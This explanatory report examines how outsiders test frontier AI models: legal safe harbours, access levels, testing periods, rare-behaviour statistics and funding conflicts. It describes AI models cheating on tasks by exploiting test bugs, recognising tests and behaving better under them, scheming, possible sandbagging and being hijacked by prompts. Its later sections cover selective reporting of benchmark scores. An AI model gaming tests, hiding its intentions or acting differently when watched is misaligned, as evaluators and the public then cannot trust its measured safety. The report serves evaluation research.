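Even when researchers have access to a model, the company's terms of service often forbid the kind of testing that safety research requires, as Bommasani and colleagues explain. A researcher who breaks those terms risks a ban or even legal action. One company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the tests had ended. A suspension like that would do more harm to a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the account than to a federal agency.

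In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect people who test AI models in good faith and in the public interest. Independent cybersecurity testers already have similar protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* includes a proposal for Congress to add a safe harbour to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, and to offer rewards for finding safety flaws. According to the proposal, leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few of them offered good-faith researchers concrete protection.

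A safe harbour would need rules about who qualifies, because someone looking for dangerous information can claim to be a researcher and may send the same prompts as one. The rules could require researchers to register with the company first, but the company would then know which accounts to watch, and a covert test like GAO's would be impossible. The safe harbour could instead protect researchers who follow set rules after testing, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. This would still allow covert tests, although the company might suspend an account before it learned what the researcher was doing.

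Bommasani and colleagues also want rules on how much notice a developer should get, and a way to pass warnings to everyone affected. For instance, if an image model readily produces sexual images of children, the suppliers of its training data need to check their datasets, and companies that build on the model need to check their products.

The idea was still mostly a proposal in late 2026. In November, Adan and colleagues described loss of access and legal threats as current risks for researchers, and wrote that people had called for a safe harbour. Congress has considered a related bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (text dated 22 July 2026), which would deal with incidents involving frontier models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would let members of the public report incidents confidentially but leaves out the whistleblower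 protections of an earlier proposal.

A reporting channel lets researchers report a finding, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from punishing them for how they got it. The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. GAO's discovery that a chatbot would help plan an attack doesn't seem to fit any of these unless someone carries out the attack.

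### Who has the means to test

Far fewer members of the public test AI models than use them. Adan and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. Companies price access in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency makes every test more expensive. The same work also tends to cost more in less common languages because it takes more tokens.

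Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, asking who designed each evaluation and who controlled its money, computers and model access. The table shows the six evaluations that Africans designed and that involved running models.

| Project | Main resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Uhura | Commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
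| AfroBench | Temporary credits from two providers | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| InkubaLM, by Lelapa AI | Free Microsoft cloud credits | Partial |
| Speech recognition, by Sunbird AI | Foundation grant | High, but limited by cost |
| SAfriSenti | The team's institutional hardware and paid cloud services | High, but limited by reliance on volunteers |

Teams that controlled a project's design but not its resources never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They also describe the 12 projects as a documented pattern, not a statistical finding. Still, Uhura illustrates the practical difficulty. Its team relied on free credits from OpenAI to evaluate models that included OpenAI's own. Nothing suggests that OpenAI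 influenced the results, but the team would need someone to renew the credits to repeat the work on the next model.

Good evaluation doesn't always require much money. The SAfriSenti team had no outside funding, and Sunbird AI's study used about 20 hours on advanced chips. A study led from Barcelona used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics card. No African institution designed that evaluation or did the analysis, and Adan and colleagues conclude that the obstacle there was a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

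Governments' joint tests divide the work in a similar way. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. There is also no record of Canada running models in any of the three published exercises, so wealth doesn't fully explain which countries get to run the tests.

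The automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Earlier joint testing had found that models answering in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave partial harmful instructions. A native speaker can spot such an answer, but an unreliable automated scorer may well record it as a refusal.

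## How much access and time a first test needs

Anyone with an account who speaks Kiswahili can catch a chatbot adding a disclaimer to harmful instructions. Finding out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test takes much more access and time. A tester may need the model's reasoning traces, a version without safeguards, access to its internal workings, and enough time to use them all, and only the developer has all of these from the start.

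### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an outside tester needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. It classes model access as black-box, grey-box or white-box.

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the output, sometimes including the reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60 per cent of the time. A black-box tester has to ask the question many times to estimate that figure. If the model answers with a single letter, a tester with log-probabilities can get the figure by asking once. Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model (train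 it further on their own examples), which can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss.

White-box access lets testers see the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output). Testers can use these to search directly for weaknesses or to look for internal signs of deception.

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three access levels (AL):

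| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with earlier checkpoints, reasoning traces and a version trained not to refuse | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds the developer's test methods and the model's settings | At least 20 business days | How capable the model is, with more confidence, and whether its safeguards survive targeted attacks |
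| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Adds the contents of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release depends on the result. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement to have Goodfire study its models' internal workings suggests that this is starting to change.

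More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for too little of another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has seen all the training data.

### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code accepts three standards for this: "best practice", "the state of the art", or something "more innovative". They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

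The match is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and part of it is inferred. For example, the Code requires companies to give outsiders who monitor a released model access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to its reasoning traces. They argue that evaluators who test a model before release should get the same access, because the security risk is similar. They accept that the Code leaves room for disagreement, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

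The Code is more precise about time. It calls at least 20 business days (four weeks) appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The word "most" leaves room for shorter tests. The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

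Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, suggests a simpler rule. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This would make "appropriate" much easier to check. But it would also reward a company for not running its own white-box tests, so the rule needs a minimum level of access. Apollo's minimum includes raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations.

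### Testing periods

Most published testing periods are much shorter than four weeks. The table uses dates that miclchen collected from evaluators' reports and developers' system cards, except in the last row, which uses the dates Diario TI gave for AISI's hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took a single week |
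| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI | Four days |

None of these periods reaches 20 business days. METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before the release, came closest among the recent cases miclchen found. Many companies don't disclose the period, so the typical test may be longer or shorter. OpenAI called the work it and its partners did before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't give the length of METR's test.

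Even a published testing time can be ambiguous. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini listed METR's testing time as 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

Charnock and colleagues expect testers with one to three weeks to find mostly obvious problems. These testers can try basic prompts and run tests they already have, but they usually lack time to design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat runs that failed. Apollo had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, and the model came out on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. That was the right decision, because a hurried assessment could have looked like approval.

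During a longer test, such as one lasting 20 business days, the developer may change the model so much that the version the evaluators studied is too different from the one customers get. Releases also come so quickly that long tests can overlap. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Claude Mythos 5.1, so an evaluator that spent four weeks on each model would have had to test both at once.

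### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Testers need the most time when looking for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, that chance is just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees nothing wrong in 300 runs can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit.

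Even a much lower rate matters for a product with millions of users. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would happen about 100 times in a million uses, but a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once.

Software can ask a chatbot 30,000 short questions in eight days, at about 156 an hour. Long tasks are much harder to run at that scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, and finishing them in eight days would require running about 2,400 at once.

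Real test runs are seldom fully independent. A tester might try ten scenarios 30 times each, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where every repeat gives the same result, the 300 runs amount to ten observations, and a clean result would be compatible with misbehaviour in as many as 26 per cent of such scenarios.

The calculation also assumes that the test scenarios resemble real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says it is difficult to get results that apply outside the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, told NPR that testing whole systems or groups of agents, instead of a single model, adds sources of variation.

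Deeper access can help testers assess some rare behaviour. With log-probabilities, a tester may be able to see, without waiting for a particular dangerous answer to appear, that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. This works best for short, predictable answers, because an agent on a long task can misbehave in too many ways for anyone to list them and add up their chances.

### Why a capability score is usually a lower bound

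Solving a hard task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, tools or a larger budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to bring out all of a model's capabilities. After release, attackers have months to try and can learn from one another. A score from a one-week test is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

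A test score may be too high if the model saw the questions in training or cheated. A tester may also get more out of the model than an attacker could, for example by using a version without refusals. But a developer that relies on this difference has to keep the model's weights secure, because someone who stole them could remove the safeguards too.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours) come from the same tests. They differ only in how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow.

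METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting them as successes would make the estimate at least 24 times as high. Depending on which figure they saw, readers could think that OpenAI was still catching up with Anthropic or that it had made an enormous leap.

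The lower figure, 11.3 hours, counts cheating runs as failures because a model that finds the answer in hidden source code hasn't shown that it can do the work. That figure may be too low, since the model might have been able to do the work without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs instead left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting confidence interval stretches from less than two working days to more than five working years.

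More access would not have settled how to count runs in which the model cheated. METR already had the final checkpoint, a version described as "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning traces. How to count those runs is a judgement about what the test should measure, and testers can reasonably disagree. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found less cheating. METR sensibly published all three estimates and explained why it didn't trust any of them.

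### When a model recognises the test

Awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is, just as cheating can make it look more capable. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that the rate of such awareness had risen from 1–2 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Some models looked for files with names such as "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader required. In May 2026, Apollo Research found a higher rate of test awareness in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before (*Scheming research*).

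Apollo and OpenAI had tested whether this awareness changes behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. So the model misbehaved less when it thought it was being tested, though still fairly often.

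When a model suspects it is being tested, reassuring results are weakened more than alarming ones. Misbehaviour still reveals a problem, but the model may be behaving well only because of the test. Suppose a tester sees 300 clean runs, but the model recognised half of them as tests. If only the other 150 are good evidence, the tester can rule out misbehaviour rates above about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

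The tester often can't tell which half to discard. Anthropic found unspoken signs of awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5 per cent of cases, although the model mentioned it in only 0.8 per cent. Another method, which translates activations into ordinary language, showed signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time when the model had never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

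Apollo Research uses these results to argue for white-box access, and they are probably the best argument for it. A tester limited to prompts and outputs could not have done any of these experiments. But the methods are indirect, and there is no independent record of what a model has recognised to check the results against.

An essay on Redwood Research's blog concludes that current alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards suggest. It argues that models are probably aware of the tests, that testers may not be bringing out the models' full abilities, and that a model could plausibly underperform on purpose without anyone noticing. Running several such tests doesn't help much if they share the same weaknesses.

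### Testing before the final checkpoint

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a product before its release, as carmakers do with crash tests, isn't adequate for AI. That approach suits cars because they mainly endanger people once people start driving them. The Hugging Face break-in made the argument much more concrete because it happened during internal testing. Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in.

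Apollo also wants to test earlier because of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer doesn't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it both avoids obvious misbehaviour while the developer can oversee it and reasons too obscurely for people to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

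A model might meet both conditions at the end of training but not in the middle. An early checkpoint might state its intentions openly, and later training might then stop the model from stating them without removing the underlying goal. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this and that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge, but it considers the scenario likely enough to prepare for.

How developers use tests during training adds to the problem. The commentator nostalgebraist, after reading Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, objected that the company seemed to run the same tests on many snapshots, use the results to guide training, and release a snapshot once it passed enough of the tests. This process guarantees that the released model passes, so passing is much weaker evidence.

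A pass is weaker evidence if the developer tested several snapshots to get it. Suppose a set of tests catches a misaligned snapshot 80 per cent of the time. One misaligned snapshot has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the developer tests ten and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 89 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower because successive snapshots are similar, but an outsider who sees only the final pass can't tell how many attempts came before it.

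Apollo proposes three ways for outsiders to examine a training run:

- **Checkpoint tests.** The developer runs the evaluator's tests on earlier checkpoints, or gives the evaluator access through an API. Apollo prefers the second option because the evaluator can follow up on odd results.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines the training examples, the tasks and rewards, and what the model did during training. This could show whether training had actually rewarded the model for scheming.
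- **Process reviews.** The developer shares a log of the problems it noticed during training and how it responded to them.

The process reviews are meant to guard against training that teaches a model only to write nicer reasoning. Staff who see alarming reasoning may respond by training the model on nicer examples. Each correction may be sensible, but enough of them could have this effect. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much correction of this kind is too much.

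Apollo plans to carry out such assessments, so it stands to gain if they become normal, but others have reached similar conclusions. AISI describes testing at intervals throughout a model's life as a more sophisticated approach, for instance when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks. Testing at such points would take fewer resources than testing every checkpoint and would focus on the models most likely to pose new risks.

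METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed misbehaviour and reported it, and would presumably notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, they may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give Apollo selected checkpoints and records of changes to training, so there may soon be some evidence on how well such access works.

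### Security and cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful about outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks from outside evaluation: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and evaluation organisations. In August 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR. It gave access only to public models, but a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more dangerous.

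Grey-box access can expose more than a company intends. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester can use log-probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture. A malicious evaluator could also use a version that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator that works with several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

Companies can reduce many of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through an API. They can also issue temporary accounts, record what evaluators do, or show them sensitive documents in a secure room. Apollo Research points out that the cybersecurity industry has dealt with similar problems.

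These measures protect some secrets better than others. Training data and reasoning traces are mostly valuable in bulk, so a company can let evaluators study them on its own machines and limit how much data leaves. But an idea about how to design or train a model may fit into two sentences. Network controls can't stop an evaluator who knows the idea from sharing it, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

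Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to protect their private test questions, because a leaked test soon stops measuring anything useful. Letting the developer run an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints protects the model from the evaluator, but it gives the questions to the company whose models they are meant to test.

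The simplest objection is that a test of the final checkpoint delays the release for as long as it lasts, and someone at the company has to answer questions and manage the access. Apollo replies that evaluators can examine a training run while it is in progress, so their work needn't delay the launch. It would still take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest adopting shared standards, which would shorten negotiations, and having one employee at each company coordinate the evaluators' work.

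Evaluators also need money and staff to use the access they get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that frequent releases and soaring computing costs were straining the researchers who test frontier models. Deeper access can add to the strain, because evaluators have to read the training records and run the extra experiments. If a company sends thousands of pages a few days before launch, evaluators probably won't be able to use most of them.

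## Money, dependence and selective reporting

Some evaluators get money and computing power from the companies whose models they test. This can change what they find or publish, even if nobody lies. A tester who hopes for another contract may stop looking for problems a little sooner or describe an ambiguous result a little more favorably.

### Four ways to influence a tester

Payment includes salaries, fees, shares and free computing credits. A tester who takes no payment may still depend on a developer for access to its next model. A developer can also choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient, or run several tests and publish only the best result. The table shows how these four channels of influence apply to each kind of tester.

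| Tester | Payment | Continued access | Choice of evaluator | Choice of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff draw salaries and often own shares | Secure for the company, though staff can lose their jobs | Managers pick the team | The company decides what goes into the system card |
| Government | Politicians set the budget | Developers can usually refuse | Politicians appoint the leaders | Officials decide which models to report on |
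| Independent evaluator | Donors, or fees and credits from developers | Developers can decline to invite them back | The developer usually picks them | Some contracts let the developer approve or redact reports |
| Public | Grants, credits or income from an audience | Companies can close accounts | Anyone can test, but developers pick which public scores to advertise | Striking results spread further than dull ones |

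These pressures can favour either reassuring or alarming results. A developer gains from a high score for capability and a low one for risk. A donor who fears AI may prefer to fund evaluators who find alarming things, and a journalist will get more readers with a story about a chatbot that helps plan a murder than with one about a chatbot that refuses. If 1,000 people try to break a chatbot and only the three who succeed post about it, readers won't hear about the 997 who failed.

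A government may want its own country's models to look strong and a rival's to look weak. The American testing centre reportedly has an informal channel to a White House office, which would make it easier for politicians to act on that wish.

Adan and colleagues cite Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. They therefore treat a philanthropic grant as giving an evaluator more control than free credits, which a provider can withdraw at its own discretion. METR refuses payment from developers, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on them for access.

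### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should hire and pay an auditor comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

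The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of taking measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
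4. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

The fixed fee was 45,000 rupees, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. The lower price wouldn't have covered the required measurements at most plants, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. When the researchers had the readings repeated, 59 per cent of plants were over the limit. The auditors had reported that 73 per cent of plants were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

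Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limits. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. The plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

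Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some weaker evidence that the bonus had an effect. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Gujarat already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and threatened to decertify them for false reports. None of these safeguards worked well while plants chose and paid their auditors. This lesson probably applies to AI, where an accreditation scheme for auditors could fail in the same way.

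Other parts of the trial would be harder to copy in AI testing. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, but it can repeat a test of an unreleased model only if the developer keeps the same checkpoint and grants the same access. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to cut off plants' utilities, and had done so at least once to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial, so the plants had a strong reason to respond to honest audits. Many of the Gujarat auditors had evidently made up readings, but there is no comparable evidence against the main AI evaluators.

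### Industry money in drug trials

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, but most of it comes from comparing existing studies rather than from experiments. The largest summary is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results matched or were similar to those of earlier reviews.

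*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier version of the Cochrane review, which covered 48 papers. The review found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harms.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives more recent figures. The results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 per cent of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and 80.1 per cent of the 106 with mixed funding. The odds of a favourable result were therefore roughly 12 to 1 and 4 to 1, an odds ratio of 2.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4). All of these trials had some industry money, so the comparison doesn't show how trials without any would have turned out.

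Sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference. A company has good reason to fund trials of drugs it already expects to work. It might also compare its drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. AI developers can make similar choices when they pick benchmarks and rival models for a launch announcement.

Applying medicine's numbers to AI would be wrong, though. Researchers can compare thousands of medical trials because many are fairly uniform and most have declared funders. AI has far fewer matched evaluations with and without developer funding. The medical evidence is a good reason to ask who funded an AI evaluation, but it doesn't show how much to adjust the score.

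### How choosing the best score inflates it

A published score can mislead even if the tester measured everything honestly. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has about a 16 per cent chance of scoring more than 10 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82 per cent.

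If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the ten scores will be about 15 points above the truth on average. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of variants.

| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few variants add the most inflation. The inflation is proportional to the measurement error, so a test with an error of 5 points would produce half as much as one with an error of 10. If the variants differ in quality, the highest score will tend to belong to a better model, and part of the gain will be real.

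### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these contests. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March, and academic labs had tested none. A developer could withdraw a private variant without its score becoming public.

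To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the two identical copies had scored within the expected statistical error. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. But a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of error, so the reply doesn't answer the objection about selection.

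The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is. Arena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the calculation above if the error was about 5 points. Arena also complained that the study's simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. The study is open to this criticism because it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

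Arena's strongest argument is that the inflation fades as new users vote. Suppose luck gives a variant a 15-point advantage in its first 2,000 votes. That advantage would shrink to about 8 points after 4,000 total votes and to 1.5 after 20,000. The score is therefore most inflated around the launch, when journalists and customers are most likely to look at it.

Arena promised to mark some scores as "provisional" until a released model had received 2,000 new votes. The mark would apply only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so it would not apply to the ten variants in the example above. If Arena gave the old and new votes equal weight, about half of the inflation from the first 2,000 votes would remain when Arena removed the mark.

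In its first response, Arena had emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter private variants. It had helped Cohere, an AI company, test nine of them. Many of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience with the leaderboard prompted the research.

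Outsiders can't say how much the 27 variants helped Meta, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. A more basic problem is that Meta's leaderboard entry wasn't the model people got when they downloaded Llama 4. In a statement quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. More votes would have corrected a lucky score, but the score still wouldn't have applied to the released model.

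### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult unpublished maths problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said its new o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of them. The previous record was 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark on the day of the o3 announcement.

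The acknowledgement didn't mention that OpenAI had most of the questions and answers. This became widely known in January 2025, after a contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the solutions for all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It had asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch.

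Epoch AI could at least have told the contributors that an AI company was paying, because its agreement allowed this disclosure. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologised and wrote that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI".

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Some readers of the post replied that OpenAI could still use the problems to compare versions of a model during development. Choosing the version with the best FrontierMath score would inflate the result, just as choosing the best of ten variants would. Competitors without the problems could not do this.

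None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported it accurately. But he said, according to The Decoder, that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. The public first heard about o3's result from OpenAI, and for a month few readers knew that the company had paid for the test and held most of the answers.

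### CAISI's report on DeepSeek

A government can favour its national industry without taking any money from it. At the end of September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which concluded that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

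According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests in a jailbreaking test, compared with 8 per cent for American models. One DeepSeek model was also 12 times as likely as the American ones to let malicious prompts hijack an AI agent. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model, for similar performance.

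The obvious criticism of the report is that it served national policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations in July, and the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*). Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, warned that relying on DeepSeek's models was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The report's choice of measures is also open to question. For example, it measured adoption, which reflects the market and is of little use to a customer judging a model's safety.

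A political motive wouldn't make CAISI's measurements wrong. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a sceptic with enough hardware can repeat any test that uses public questions. The gap between 94 and 8 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may depend on which jailbreaks CAISI tried.

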